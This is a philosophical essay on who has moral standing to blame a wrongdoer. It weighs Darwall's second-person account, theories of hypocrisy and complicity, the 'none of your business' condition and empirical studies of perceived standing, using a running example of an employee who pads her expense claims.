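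The philosopher R. Jay Wallace doubts that outsiders need any authority. In a passage that Darwall quotes, Wallace considers his own indignation at how Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, treated dissidents. Mugabe had good reason to treat them humanely, but that reason did not come from Wallace's authority. If anyone's authority was at issue, it was the dissidents'.

Darwall agrees that only the dissidents have individual authority here, but he thinks this leaves Wallace with two unattractive accounts of his own indignation. If Wallace only tells Mugabe what he owes the dissidents, he is informing Mugabe rather than blaming him. If he presses Mugabe to comply without the authority to do so, his blame is just a kind of force. Darwall instead holds that the outsider seconds a demand that the moral community already makes of everyone.

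Wallace could say that he is supporting the dissidents' demand, as someone might support a friend by telling her debtor to repay her. That seems to describe much indignation well. But supporting a demand may require standing too. In most committees, for example, only a member can second a motion. Darwall can likewise say that Wallace's support counts because Wallace and Mugabe belong to the same moral community.

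Darwall adds that the dissidents could not have their individual authority unless everyone had representative authority. To accept their complaint, Mugabe would have to blame himself for something that anyone could condemn, not merely see it from his victims' point of view.

### Does authority over oneself extend to others?

The move from the fifth step to the sixth is the hardest to defend. Even if Ana can accept a demand only by making it of herself, it does not obviously follow that she may make it of anyone else. A tenant who holds herself to paying the rent on time has no authority to collect rent from her neighbours. Nor would she gain that authority just by understanding tenancy law and being good at collecting rent, since people often have competence without authority, or the reverse.

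Darwall can reply that a moral demand, unlike the rent owed to a landlord, does not belong to anyone in particular. When Ana blames herself for cheating, she holds herself to a demand that applies to everybody. She and her colleague both have the authority to make this demand, so that authority cannot depend on being either one of them. They have in common the ability to make the demand and accept it. It would be arbitrary to limit Ana's use of this authority to herself.

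This is a strong reply to someone who accepts that people may make moral demands of one another but wants to exclude Ana. It is much weaker against someone who thinks that people answer only to themselves, or only to God. In the passage Darwall relies on, Mill says that a wrongdoer ought to be punished in some way, whether by the law, by the opinion of others or by "the reproaches of his own conscience". If conscience can be enough, Ana might be accountable for every false claim even if no other human being has the authority to reproach her.

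Darwall answers the religious version of this view in discussing Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist who traced moral obligation to God's commands. In *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, Stern (2014) reports Darwall's argument that anyone who thinks God's authority is legitimate must allow that people have authority over themselves, and therefore over one another. The disputed step is again the one from authority over oneself to authority over others. A believer could agree that she must judge herself by God's law and still hold that only God may judge her neighbour.

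It is also unclear whether people who are answerable for wrongs must be entitled to call others to answer. Darwall defines being responsible to someone in terms of that person's authority. If Ana is responsible to her manager, then the manager has authority, but it doesn't follow that Ana has any. A private likewise answers to a sergeant who does not answer to the private.

Darwall therefore needs to show that the sergeant's authority rests on something he and the private share. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, explains how Darwall tries to do this. The sergeant expects the private to treat the order as a reason, not only as a threat. This requires a point of view from which both can see that military rank gives the private a reason to obey. From that point of view, the sergeant is addressing a person who happens to be a soldier, and as persons they are equals.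 The sergeant can therefore order only what the private can accept consistently with his own dignity.

Carbonell describes someone whom others constantly hold responsible but who can never hold them responsible. This would then be an injustice rather than a limit on that person's authority. Korsgaard quotes Darwall's remark that "not even universal disrespect can destroy the dignity of free and rational persons".

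### Korsgaard's objections

Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, thinks the idea of a second-personal reason is an important advance because it explains the difference between owing you something and merely having a duty about how to treat you. For instance, we have a duty to take care of works of art, but we don't owe it to them. But she objects that Darwall starts in the wrong place.

Korsgaard starts with authority over oneself. When I notice that I am tempted to do something, I can ask whether the temptation gives me a good reason to do it. By answering, I lay down a rule for myself, and I am accountable to myself if I break it. So a reflective person has what Korsgaard calls a second-personal voice within before anyone else demands anything of her. Korsgaard admits that this does not show that we are accountable to other people. It shows that I owe it to myself to treat you well, and we need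 second-personal reasons to show that I owe it to you.

Darwall denies that reasoning about what to do commits a person to morality. He imagines a naive practical reasoner, who takes his desires to reveal what is valuable in the world and acts to bring it about. Darwall thinks such a person is rational but knows nothing of moral demands. Korsgaard uses the same kind of example against him, imagining a commander and a soldier who are equally naive. Both believe it is simply a fact about the world that inferiors have a reason to obey superiors. The commander gives an order, and the soldier accepts it as a reason and holds himself accountable for carrying it out. They seem to satisfy the conditions for a successful demand, though neither has to think they are equals.

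Darwall could reply by appealing to his view that no claim about authority or accountability follows from premises that leave these notions out. If the soldier believes that rank entitles officers to command and makes soldiers answerable, he already believes in second-personal authority and is not naive in the intended sense. But this reply only corrects the description of the soldier, without showing that the authority he believes in is equal. The soldier agrees with the commander that the order is valid, and he may also be able to tell when an order is invalid. That leaves open whether he may reprimand the commander for giving an invalid order.

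Darwall could add equality as a premise, and most readers would grant it. His argument would then explain what equals presuppose when they blame one another, but it would no longer derive their equality from the act of making a demand. Fritz and Miller, whose account of hypocrisy also begins from the equality of persons, can assume equality without proving that every demand presupposes it.

Korsgaard also objects that the second-person standpoint looks optional. Someone might never resent anything, demand anything or hold anyone responsible. Darwall points out that living this way is psychologically very difficult, and that even Stalin felt resentment and tried to justify himself. As Korsgaard notes, Darwall admits that this does not show that people ought to see one another from the second-person standpoint. He also replies that a person who stays out of the practice would fail to appreciate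 reasons that others can confirm from a more comprehensive point of view. Korsgaard asks how such a person could discover this failure without a reason to take up that point of view. Korsgaard also asks how we can presuppose that others are able to govern themselves if we learn of this ability only by making demands.

Hanisch and Pauer-Studer (2014), in *Grazer Philosophische Studien*, describe another defence, in which Darwall draws on the German philosopher J. G. Fichte to argue that we cannot escape the standpoint. Fichte thought that one person summons another to decide freely how to respond. In his contribution to the same issue, Darwall prefers this to Kant's account of rights, in which having a right against someone amounts to being justified in coercing them. On Fichte's account, other people properly acknowledge a right by complying freely. But Fichte may not help Darwall show that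 the standpoint is inescapable, because Darwall reports that Fichte derives rights against others in a community from a person's free and arbitrary decision to live with them, and a person could presumably decide otherwise.

The objection matters less in Ana's office, where everyone already resents, demands and apologises. But if authority came from taking part in these practices, being a moral agent would only make people eligible to acquire it. Darwall needs the stronger claim that moral agents have this authority whether or not they take part.

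### Does the demand create the obligation?

Darwall holds both that addressing a demand to people gives them reasons they would otherwise lack and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this same way. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* presents this as a kind of paradox. A sergeant who orders her troops to fall in gives them a new reason. If moral demands worked like this, nobody would be obliged to keep off your foot until you told them to. But if the obligation already existed, it is hard to see what the demand adds.

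Darwall replies that moral demands already exist when somebody blames a wrongdoer. The obligation depends on there being an authority to make the demand, whether or not any individual exercises that authority. The man standing on your foot was already subject to a demand to stay off it, and you second that demand when you complain. So Darwall's account of blame differs from Herstein's, on which the critic's demand adds a new reason.

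It is less clear who makes the original demand. Stern recalls Elizabeth Anscombe's doubts about replacing God with society, since actual societies have persecuted minorities and tolerated slavery. Darwall's moral community is instead an ideal one, whose demands are those people could legitimately make. Stern asks how a demand from an ideal community can bind actual people any more than a contract they never signed. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* also considers and rejects this appeal to an ideal.

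The related charge of circularity is correct, since Darwall defines authority, responsibility to someone, valid demands and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. A valid demand, for example, is one that somebody has the authority to make, and a person has authority over you if you have a second-personal reason to comply with her valid demands. Darwall accepts the circularity and argues that claims using these concepts cannot be justified by claims that use none of them.

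Gilbert, in *Rights and Demands*, finds a similar pattern in the best-known theories of rights. They either allow someone to have a right to something without the standing to demand it, or presuppose that standing. Darwall's theory seems to presuppose it. The theory can still be informative, just as studying selling can teach us a good deal about buying, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that anyone has the authority to make moral demands.

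Stern questions whether obligations depend on demands at all. He adds a passer-by to Darwall's example. A man is standing on someone's foot and won't move, the victim is in agony, and the passer-by could easily help. Most people would say that the passer-by is obliged to help. The obvious reason is the victim's pain, but Darwall treats pain as a reason that does not depend on anybody's authority.

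Darwall could say that the victim would rightly resent being ignored, and so has the authority to demand help. Stern agrees that the passer-by would wrong the victim by walking on. But he thinks the passer-by may be obliged to help because of that wrong, and that the victim's authority to complain may come afterwards. The passer-by could fulfil the obligation without thinking of any demand.

If Stern is right, obligation does not consist in anyone's authority to make demands, and Darwall's first step needs another defence. Victims would still have standing, because people usually have grounds to complain when others wrong them. The authority of third parties would be harder to explain, because Darwall holds that they share the authority that makes an act obligatory, and on Stern's account there may be no such authority.

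### Agents without claims, and patients without demands

Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, distinguishes concern for a person's welfare from respect for her authority. Parents who press their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli may be right that it would do her good, but they still fail to respect her authority to make such choices for herself.

Some people suppose that a machine would have no welfare, so nothing could go well or badly for it. Nobody could owe kindness to such an agent. But if it had second-personal competence, it would have the authority to make demands. Darwall counts this authority as part of a person's dignity, so others would owe the agent respect for it. On his theory, others would owe any moral agent at least this respect.

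Such a being might have few complaints of its own, since no one could do much to injure it, so its individual authority would seldom matter. But its representative authority would not depend on whether it could be injured, and it could still hold Ana accountable for cheating her colleagues.

Slaves were moral agents, but their owners treated them as though they were owed almost nothing. Korsgaard finds it especially perverse to give a slave commands, because the owner relies on the slave's capacity to understand and respond while treating the slave as an object. She thinks Darwall is too reluctant to call this a contradiction. Either way, his theory implies that a slave has full authority to condemn the owner, even if no court or neighbour will listen.

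On Darwall's account, a being that is owed consideration but is not an agent, such as a baby or a dog, cannot share representative authority, because it cannot understand a demand as valid or hold itself to one. (Darwall allows that children gain standing as they mature.) Its individual authority is more puzzling. Darwall says that we might well have obligations to very young children and animals, but he sets these cases aside. Yet he holds that someone to whom we owe an obligation has the authority to demand that we fulfil it. If we owe it to a dog not to kick it, the dog would seem to have an authority that it can never use.

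Darwall says that the moral community can speak on behalf of animals. Stern compares this with Dr Seuss's Lorax, who speaks for the trees, and objects that on this view we strictly have no obligations to animals themselves. He finds it more natural to say that a dog's suffering can be enough to oblige its owner to take it to the vet. Both accounts let a neighbour reproach an owner who refuses, but on Stern's account the owner has wronged the dog, whether or not anyone can make a demand on its behalf.

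## How do members of the moral community lose standing?

On Darwall's theory, Ana's four critics all have the same basic authority, because each of them can understand a moral demand and accept it as binding. The colleague who pads his own claims is still a moral agent, and others owe him as much consideration as before. If he nevertheless cannot call Ana to account for her padding, it must be because of something he has done. Similarly, a judge who steps aside because the defendant is her brother remains a judge and can hear the next case.

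### Three accounts of hypocrisy

The non-hypocrisy condition excludes a critic who is guilty of a similar fault and has not repaired it. Most people find the condition natural, but it needs explaining, because the colleague's taxi claims don't affect whether Ana's were false.

R. Jay Wallace, whom Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, quotes at length, thinks that blaming someone commits the blamer to examining his own conduct. Everybody has an interest in avoiding the disapproval that comes with blame. Morality protects people from it as long as they comply, and Ana gave up that protection when she cheated. The colleague has cheated in the same way, yet he behaves as if he were still protected. He therefore treats his own interest in avoiding disapproval as more important than hers, which for Wallace offends against the equal standing of persons. (By "equal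 standing" Wallace means their moral equality, rather than their eligibility to blame.)

Fritz and Miller also appeal to equality, but they add an account of what the hypocrite loses. As Snedegar and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describe it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The right to blame rests on the moral equality of persons.
2. A hypocrite is disposed to blame others for breaking a norm but not to blame himself for breaking it, and nothing justifies the difference.
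3. By making an exception of himself, he disregards the equality of persons.
4. Someone who disregards the principle on which a right rests forfeits that right.
5. So the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm.

The fourth step is an assumption, and it does not seem to hold for every right. A newspaper owner who campaigns to silence his rivals disregards the principle behind free speech, but most people think he may still publish. A defender could reply that blame is a special case. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) treats moral equality as an essential premise of the standing to blame. If so, the hypocrite's position is incoherent, because he relies on equality when he makes his demand and denies it when he exempts himself. But this incoherence alone does not show that Ana may refuse to answer him.

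The argument may also imply that too many people lose standing. Suppose the manager has never padded a claim, but she berates the staff she dislikes and lets her favourites off. She treats people unequally without good reason, so she too seems to disregard their equality. Some readers will agree that she forfeits the right to blame, but a trainee who had really cheated would more naturally ask her "Why don't you tell them off as well?" than "Who are you to talk?"

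Todd's own explanation is based on commitment rather than equality. He holds that a person has standing to blame a wrongdoer if and only if that person is committed to the values that condemn what the wrongdoer did. To be committed to a value, a person must at least accept it as genuine and have some motivation to act on it. On this view, the colleague's false claims matter because they are evidence that he is not committed to honest accounts.

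Todd separates commitment from conduct by imagining three shopkeepers, each furious about a theft from his own shop. Simon regularly shoplifts from other people. Sebastian has set out to do the same several times, but his car broke down or the shop was shut. Samuel would like to shoplift, but he has no car and there is nothing suitable within walking distance. Todd thinks none of the three has standing to blame the thief, because only luck separates them.

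Snedegar reports that Todd treats the link between commitment and standing as a fact with no deeper explanation. Ana could therefore accept everything Todd says about the colleague's character and still wonder why his character should release her from answering him. Fritz and Miller try to explain the link.

### Where the accounts disagree

The next table shows what each account seems to imply about different versions of Ana's colleague. In every version he is indignant with her.

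| The colleague | Wallace | Fritz and Miller | Todd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped padding years ago and blames himself for it | Has standing | Has standing | Has standing |
| Stopped padding years ago but shrugs off his old claims | Lacks it | Lacks it | Probably has it |
| Still gives in to temptation and feels guilty each time | Probably has it | Has standing | Doubtful if he gives in often |
| Still pads without remorse, but never voices his indignation | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
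| Has never padded, but only for want of an opportunity | Unclear | Has standing | Lacks it |

A repentant offender fairly clearly has standing to blame others if he has both reformed and blamed himself. Todd discusses Paul, who at 25 left his wife and baby to travel the world and "find himself". By 45 he has returned and become a devoted father, and he is indignant when he hears of a young man doing the same. Todd thinks Paul has standing, though his past should affect how he uses it. Paul can hardly say that he fails to understand how anyone could do such a thing, but he can say that he made the same excuses at that age and that they were self-serving.

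The accounts lead to different conclusions if the colleague has reformed without blaming himself. Suppose he would never file a false claim now, but he dismisses his old ones as what everybody did then. Fritz and Miller would say that he lacks standing because he is disposed to blame Ana and not himself. By Todd's minimal definition, he seems committed enough to have standing. Todd could reply that a man who dismisses his own fraud does not fully accept the value of honest accounts, but then commitment would include a willingness to blame oneself, and Todd's view would be closer to Fritz and Miller's.

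The colleague who keeps giving in to temptation is a harder case. Fritz and Miller think he keeps his standing, but Snedegar thinks he loses it. Todd's account seems to offer a compromise, since one lapse is compatible with commitment and a monthly habit is much less so. Snedegar objects that the verdict also depends on Ana's record. If each of them has padded once, she can fairly tell him to get off her back, but the same reply sounds weak if she pads every week, even though he is just as committed as before. This is one reason Snedegar prefers the relative moral status account, on which a blamer must have a better record than the person he blames.

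According to Snedegar, Todd suggests in later work that breaking a norm always shows a lack of commitment to it. That removes the uncertainty, but it implies that nobody is ever weak-willed about a norm to which he is committed. Ana broke the norm too, so on this view it is also hard to see how she could have standing to blame herself, even though her guilt is one of the main ways she could show that she accepts the norm. Fritz and Miller don't have this difficulty, because someone who blames herself is not exempting herself.

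Snedegar offers another case meant to trouble all of them. Frank often warns parents against risky investments, and he means it. But he is culpably gullible, and he sends $25,000 to a stranger who claims to be a deposed prince. Later that day he angrily blames his brother for putting money into a friend's business. Frank is committed to looking after his family's money, and he will blame himself as harshly when he learns the truth. Snedegar thinks the brother may still dismiss him. That seems right, but sending the money also gives the brother an excellent reason to doubt Frank's judgement about risk. This makes the case less clear, because it is hard to set that doubt aside even when we stipulate that Frank is right about his brother.

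On all three accounts, a hypocrite who keeps his indignation to himself is still at fault, but Todd argues that Wallace cannot explain why. Wallace says the hypocrite exposes others to disapproval while protecting himself from it, but silent blame exposes nobody to disapproval. Todd adds that people can blame fictional characters hypocritically. A viewer who bullies his own family may be outraged by King Joffrey, the young tyrant in *Game of Thrones*, but he cannot owe it to Joffrey to give up his own protection from blame.

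The case for a standing to *feel* blame is weaker than the case for a standing to express it. A sceptic might say that the only thing wrong with silent hypocrites is that they fail to blame themselves. Todd answers with a colleague who never replies to emails on time and never reproaches himself for it. That is annoying, but it is more annoying when he complains that your reply is late. The example shows that hypocritical blame adds something objectionable, but it doesn't show this about silent blame, because the colleague has to complain before anyone can object.

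People also say "You would have done the same" to critics with clean records. Todd distinguishes two things this may mean. If we know that only a lack of opportunity has kept the colleague from padding, we are describing his present character, and that threatens his standing. If we mean that anyone with Ana's upbringing would have padded, we are suggesting that she may be less to blame, and that applies equally to every critic.

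### Does complicity reduce to a lack of commitment?

The non-complicity condition excludes a critic who took part in the wrong. Cohen treated it separately from hypocrisy because the person who retorts "You made me do it" need not claim that the critic has done anything similar. The manager may never have filed a false claim herself, but she lacks standing to reproach Ana because she told Ana to file one. The honest colleague can still reproach Ana, since the manager's involvement doesn't affect the colleague's standing.

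Todd thinks complicity matters only as further evidence about commitment. Some of Cohen's retorts, such as "You forced me to do it", may not be about standing, because someone who was really forced is not to blame. To address the other retorts, Todd compares two commanders at a Nazi death camp. Steffen, a typical commander, hears rumours of an escape and orders a guard, Thomas, to check the fence and raise the alarm if he sees anyone. Jonas gives the same order, but he secretly opposes the regime and is protecting his cover. He picks Thomas as the guard he thinks most likely to let the prisoners go. In both cases Thomas raises the alarm and the prisoners die. On Todd's view, Jonas can condemn Thomas and Steffen cannot, although both gave the order.

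This is a good argument against the claim that involvement always removes standing. It also fits our imagined manager. She told Ana to pad because she did not much care about honest accounts, and that undermines any indignation she now shows.

Matt King offers a harder case, in which Linus is trying to give up sweets and his friend Charlie takes him to a restaurant beside an excellent ice cream shop. Linus gives in and Charlie scolds him. King allows that Charlie may have done nothing wrong, since he might reasonably have expected Linus to resist, but thinks Charlie's part in the lapse still weakens his position. Todd replies that the choice of restaurant shows that Charlie did not care enough about Linus's goal.

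That reply changes what commitment has to cover. Suppose an auditor who cares deeply about honest accounts tests the staff by telling them that nobody checks taxi receipts. Ana submits a false one, and he reproaches her. He accepts the value of honesty and acts on it every day, so he has standing by Todd's definition. But many people would sympathise with Ana if she answered, "You set me up." Todd could say that the auditor was not committed to *Ana's* staying honest, as he said of Charlie. But if we infer a lack of commitment whenever someone's involvement seems objectionable, that lack no longer explains why they lose standing.

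The same difficulty arises if the manager repents. She comes to value honest accounts, repays what her department owes and then confronts Ana over a claim that Ana filed on her old instructions. On Todd's account, she regains her standing, as Paul did. This seems acceptable if she first admits that she gave the instruction and that it was wrong. If she doesn't, Ana can object that the manager is presenting a shared wrong as Ana's alone, an objection Ana couldn't make to an equally committed newcomer. Todd's account therefore covers most ordinary complicity, but a critic's part in a wrong also affects what she must acknowledge before blaming anyone else for it.

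### When is a wrong somebody's business?

The stranger who overheard Ana has not cheated and did not encourage her. Saying that the stranger has lost standing is a little misleading, since the stranger may never have had any. The business condition requires that the wrong be the critic's concern, and Todd regards this as a different kind of requirement from the ban on hypocrisy.

In Todd's example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner, Ira, and two friends notice. Julius treats his own partner well, whereas Keegan interrupts his just as often. Ian could tell either friend to mind his own business, but he could also ask Keegan who he is to talk. If both friends stay silent, Julius's private indignation on Ira's behalf seems proper, and Keegan's does not. Todd infers that the business condition limits only what people may express. Both friends lack standing with Ian, but Keegan also lacks what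 Todd calls standing with morality. The stranger in Ana's case is like Julius, and may think as badly of her as the facts warrant.

It remains to say which wrongs are whose business. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radzik describes three kinds of case in which only a limited group may blame:

- **Wrongs to oneself.** If Ana wastes her talents, an acquaintance may think that she owes herself better without being entitled to reproach her.
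- **Wrongs within special relationships.** Friends, relatives and romantic partners have complaints against one another that outsiders should usually leave to them.
- **Wrongs whose victims need to seek vindication themselves.** If the honest colleague has been preparing to confront Ana, an outsider who shames her first may take that opportunity from him.

Radzik also notes that the reluctance to interfere gives way once a wrong is serious enough, as when a parent's harshness becomes cruelty.

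Ana's padding fits none of these descriptions very well. She cheated her firm and her colleagues, not herself. Working for the same company is hardly an intimate relationship, and a stranger's remark would not stop the honest colleague from criticizing her himself. On Radzik's list, the stranger may therefore have standing after all. We may instead be bothered by the eavesdropping, or by the severity of telling someone she ought to be ashamed over a few taxi fares.

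The legal philosopher Antony Duff gives a reason to exclude the stranger. If blaming someone presupposes that she is accountable to the members of her moral community, we can distinguish several overlapping communities, and each person belongs to only some of them. Ana belongs to the firm, the wider public, and perhaps a profession. The stranger belongs to the public but not to the firm. This distinction works well for rules that only one group has, such as a club's rule about guests. It is less decisive about fraud, which is wrong in all of Ana's communities, so someone still has to decide whether she cheated as an employee or simply as a person.

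The American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that the critic's relationship to the wrongdoer is part of blame itself. On his account, blaming someone means judging that her conduct has impaired her relationships with others, and changing one's own attitudes and intentions towards her accordingly. The honest colleague can stop trusting Ana with the shared budget. The stranger had no plans involving Ana and so has little to change, which would explain why the rebuke seems out of place.

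Critics reply that people often blame strangers. George Sher's example is car theft, where the owner usually doesn't know the thief. Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in a "moral relationship" with one another. But if every wrong impairs that relationship, every wrong is everyone's business to some degree. His account then explains why Ana's padding is more her colleagues' business than the stranger's, but it doesn't show that the stranger has no standing.

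The victim's response can also affect whether outsiders may blame the wrongdoer. Maura Priest, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, distinguishes blame on a victim's behalf from the more detached blame of a spectator. If the honest colleague forgives Ana, it might become inappropriate for his friends to keep blaming her for his sake, but a spectator could still disapprove.

Snedegar has argued that a critic and the person criticised may negotiate over whether the criticism counts as meddling. Ana could make her expenses the stranger's business by asking for an honest opinion of them. Asking the colleague who pads his own expenses would not remove the objection to his standing in the same way. She can overlook his hypocrisy, but her invitation would not correct it.

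### What do people think about standing?

These arguments rely heavily on what seems fair to the philosopher telling the story. In *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, Ghezae, Yang and Yu (2025) put similar stories to 1,316 American participants in five online studies, all but the first preregistered. Each participant read one version of a story in which one person blames another, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the blame was legitimate, appropriate and the blamer's business, and how far the blamer was the right person, and in the right position, to give it. The average of the five ratings was the measure of perceived standing.

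| Study | Participants | Example of the wrong | Main difference in perceived standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | A chef ignores a request for little salt | A chef who had done the same scored 30 points below a careful one (1.15 standard deviations) |
| 2 | 211 | A man hits his dog | A blamer who hits his own dog scored 49 points below one who does not (1.56) and 44 below one with no dog (1.38) |
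| 3 | 201 | A poor employee steals from the supermarket where he works | A poor colleague who had also stolen scored 31 points below one who had not (1.03) and 25 below a wealthy one (0.85) |
| 4 | 363 | A self-described vegan eats meat | When the blamer cited the vegan rule, another lapsed vegan scored 13 points below an ordinary meat-eater (0.45) |
| 5 | 328 | A woman downloads music illegally | Among blamers who admitted doing the same, those who felt guilty scored 7 points above those who did not (0.43) |

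The differences in the first three studies are large, and participants thought the wrongdoer was about equally blameworthy no matter who did the blaming. So people seem to separate whether someone deserves blame from who may give it. In the dog study, participants also said they would be 28 points less willing to accept blame from the hypocrite than from the kind owner.

The man with no dog has had no chance to prove his commitment, yet he scored only 6 points below the kind owner. That difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a gap of up to 16 points, so the study doesn't show that the two men are exactly equal. The wealthy man in the supermarket study did about as well. Ghezae and colleagues conclude that people assume a blamer has standing until his conduct suggests otherwise. This fits the idea that moral agents have standing by default and can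 lose it.

Ghezae and colleagues regard perceived commitment to the rule as the key mechanism, and their vegan study gives the best evidence for this. The meat-eater had the same diet in both versions, but he scored 13 points higher when he said that vegans should not eat meat than when he said that eating meat harms the environment. He had never claimed to be a vegan, so he had broken only the environmental rule. When he cited that rule, participants rated him no differently from the lapsed vegan.

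The result supports Todd less than the shared word "commitment" suggests. A meat-eater who has never accepted veganism is not committed to it, so on Todd's account he has no standing to blame anyone for breaking the vegan rule. Participants still rated him above the lapsed vegan. They seem to have judged blamers more harshly for breaking a rule that applied to them than for never accepting the rule.

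The study of illegal downloads comes closest to the case of the weak-willed colleague, because the blamer still downloads music occasionally. Guilt helped her only if she admitted what she did. When she hid it, participants who knew of her private guilt gave her no significant credit for it. This pattern is uncertain, because the test for whether admission changed the effect of guilt narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.064). Another 53 participants read that she told her roommate how guilty she felt, which made no detectable difference beyond the guilt itself. Every version of the offender scored well below a blamer who had never downloaded anything illegally. This fits poorly with Fritz and Miller's account, which implies that someone who blames herself just as she blames others should regain her standing. We can't draw conclusions about Paul from this result, because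 he stopped long ago.

Findings like these can show that a philosopher is wrong about what people ordinarily think, but they cannot establish that people are right. A whole office may mistakenly agree that the junior clerk has no business reproaching anyone. The ratings would be more direct evidence if standing consisted in a community's recognition, but even then strangers' judgments about invented characters would be a poor substitute for those of Ana's colleagues. The score also combines several things that philosophers separate. It includes a question about whose business the wrong is, and a low rating does not show whether participants thought that the hypocrite should keep quiet, that the wrongdoer could ignore him, or both. The studies did not test complicity.

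### How far does the loss extend?

Most philosophers think a hypocrite loses standing to blame only for violations of the norm he is hypocritical about. *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* (2018) states the non-hypocrisy condition for blame over a violation of some particular norm, and Snedegar calls the moral status he has in mind "a very local one". The commitment account explains this limit easily, since a man can care about honesty towards trainees and not about honesty towards accountants. The limit is harder to explain on the equality account, because if the colleague forfeits a right by disregarding the equality of persons, and all blame rests on that equality, it is unclear why he should forfeit only the right to blame people for padding. Fritz and Miller do limit the forfeiture to the norm about which he is hypocritical, but this limit seems to rest more on the ordinary judgment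 about such cases than on their argument.

The chef study suggests that ordinary verdicts are less clear-cut. Some participants read about a headwaiter who was always rude to customers and who blamed the chef for being careless. Although the headwaiter had broken a different rule, his perceived standing was 18 points lower than that of a considerate headwaiter. The drop was about 30 points when the blamer had made the same mistake as the chef. Ghezae and colleagues take this to show that the severity of the blamer's past wrong matters more than its type. However, the headwaiter is a poor test of that claim. He accuses the chef of not caring about customers, but he doesn't care about them either, so the two can be described as having broken the same rule.

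How far the loss of standing extends therefore depends on how we describe the norm. Ana's colleague has broken a rule about taxi receipts, but he has also stolen from a shared budget and deceived people who trusted him. If he blames Ana for lying to a client, she might reasonably mention his expenses. They would still be irrelevant if he blamed her for bullying a trainee, unless they showed that he cares about nobody but himself. It seems right to ask what value he is appealing to and whether his own conduct flouts it.

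People do often lose something more general. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, describe hypocrites as having undermined their claim to moral authority, a kind of standing within a particular community. Snedegar doubts that anyone needs such authority to blame others, since communities often deny it to people whose complaints are good. Todd makes a similar distinction with a film critic who publishes a glowing review of a dreadful film. She can admit the mistake the next day, but readers may not trust her judgement again for years. Similarly, the colleague might stop padding and regain his standing to blame Ana well before anyone in the office wants his opinion on ethics.

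Neither loss puts him outside the moral community. His colleagues still expect him to answer for his false claims, and he can still complain if one of them steals his coat.

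## Does a critic who sees the wrong more clearly have more standing?

Ana could face more impressive critics than the people in her office. A forensic accountant might know exactly which of her claims are false and what each one cost her colleagues. A scrupulous colleague might even repay the firm for private phone calls. An angel, a higher kind of being, might understand right and wrong far better than any human. Most people would trust any of them to say whether Ana did wrong, but it is less clear that any of them has more standing to blame her than the honest colleague.

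### Knowing better

Someone who has no idea whether Ana took the taxis should not blame her for the claims. In *The Epistemic Norm of Blame*, Coates (2016) argues that blaming people is inappropriate unless it is reasonable to believe that they are morally responsible for what they did. He starts from the view that people should assert only what it is reasonable for them to believe, and holds that a similar rule applies to what they merely imply. Someone who shouts "You jerk!" may not be asserting anything, but they imply that the other person is responsible for something, so they need reasonable grounds for believing it.

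Kelp (2019), in *The Knowledge Norm of Blaming*, proposes a stricter rule, that people should blame someone for an act only if they know it was wrong. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo got in by climbing the fence. Any given spectator is very likely to be a gatecrasher, but it seems wrong to blame a particular spectator on those figures alone. It also sounds absurd to say "I blame you for gatecrashing, but I don't know that it was wrong of you", and anyone who blames others can expect to be asked "How do you know?" Many philosophers use parallel observations about assertion to argue that people should assert only what they know. Kelp concludes that if those observations support a knowledge rule for assertion, the ones about blame support a knowledge rule for blame.

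Either rule requires a blamer to have some recognition of the wrong, but neither gives more standing to people who have more than enough. If the honest colleague has checked Ana's claims against the taxi company's records, he knows that she cheated. The accountant would be a better witness because she could also explain how the fraud worked and prove it in court, but that does not seem to make Ana answerable to her in any way that Ana wasn't already answerable to him.

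Ignorance and lack of standing also call for different replies. Ana can ask an ignorant critic how he knows, and he can answer by producing the records. The records are no answer to "Who are you to talk?" Unless Yaure is right that standing is only evidence of accuracy, a critic can therefore have good recognition without standing, or standing without good recognition:

| | Recognises the wrong well | Recognises it poorly |
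|---|---|---|
| **Has standing to blame Ana** | The honest colleague who has checked her claims | An honest trainee who shares the travel budget but can't tell a false claim from a late one |
| **Lacks standing to blame Ana** | The former auditor who pads his own claims | A colleague who pads his own claims and accuses Ana on the strength of gossip |

The trainee should find out more before she blames anyone, but her own conduct doesn't disqualify her from doing so. The auditor has to change his conduct first.

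Expertise can seem to raise a critic's standing, probably because only an expert can tell that certain decisions are bad. If a surgeon makes a bad decision in the middle of an operation, for example, we may think that only another surgeon is in a position to blame him. The other surgeon meets a requirement that the rest of us fail, and a more eminent surgeon would have no further advantage.

In *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*, Isserow (2024) argues that we regularly break two rules of blame, that it must have adequate grounds and that it must be proportionate. We break them because people's circumstances can partly excuse what they do, and others are unreliable at detecting those circumstances. A more perceptive critic would break these rules less often. She might also blame people less, because she would notice excuses that others miss.

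### Equality above a threshold

A critic needs some recognition of the wrong to have standing but gains no further standing from having more, which may seem odd. John Rawls faced a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that human beings are entitled to equal justice because they can form a conception of their own good and have a sense of justice, yet people have these abilities to different degrees. He explained the equal entitlement with the idea of a range property. Being inside a circle is such a property, because all the points inside are equally inside, even though some are closer to the centre. Likewise, everyone who has the required abilities to a certain minimum degree is equally entitled to justice.

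Rawls was explaining who is entitled to justice, not who may blame, but the idea carries over naturally to Darwall's theory. If standing comes, as Darwall holds, from being able to respond to moral demands, then everyone who has enough of this ability has equal standing. The angel has more of the ability than the honest colleague, but no more standing.

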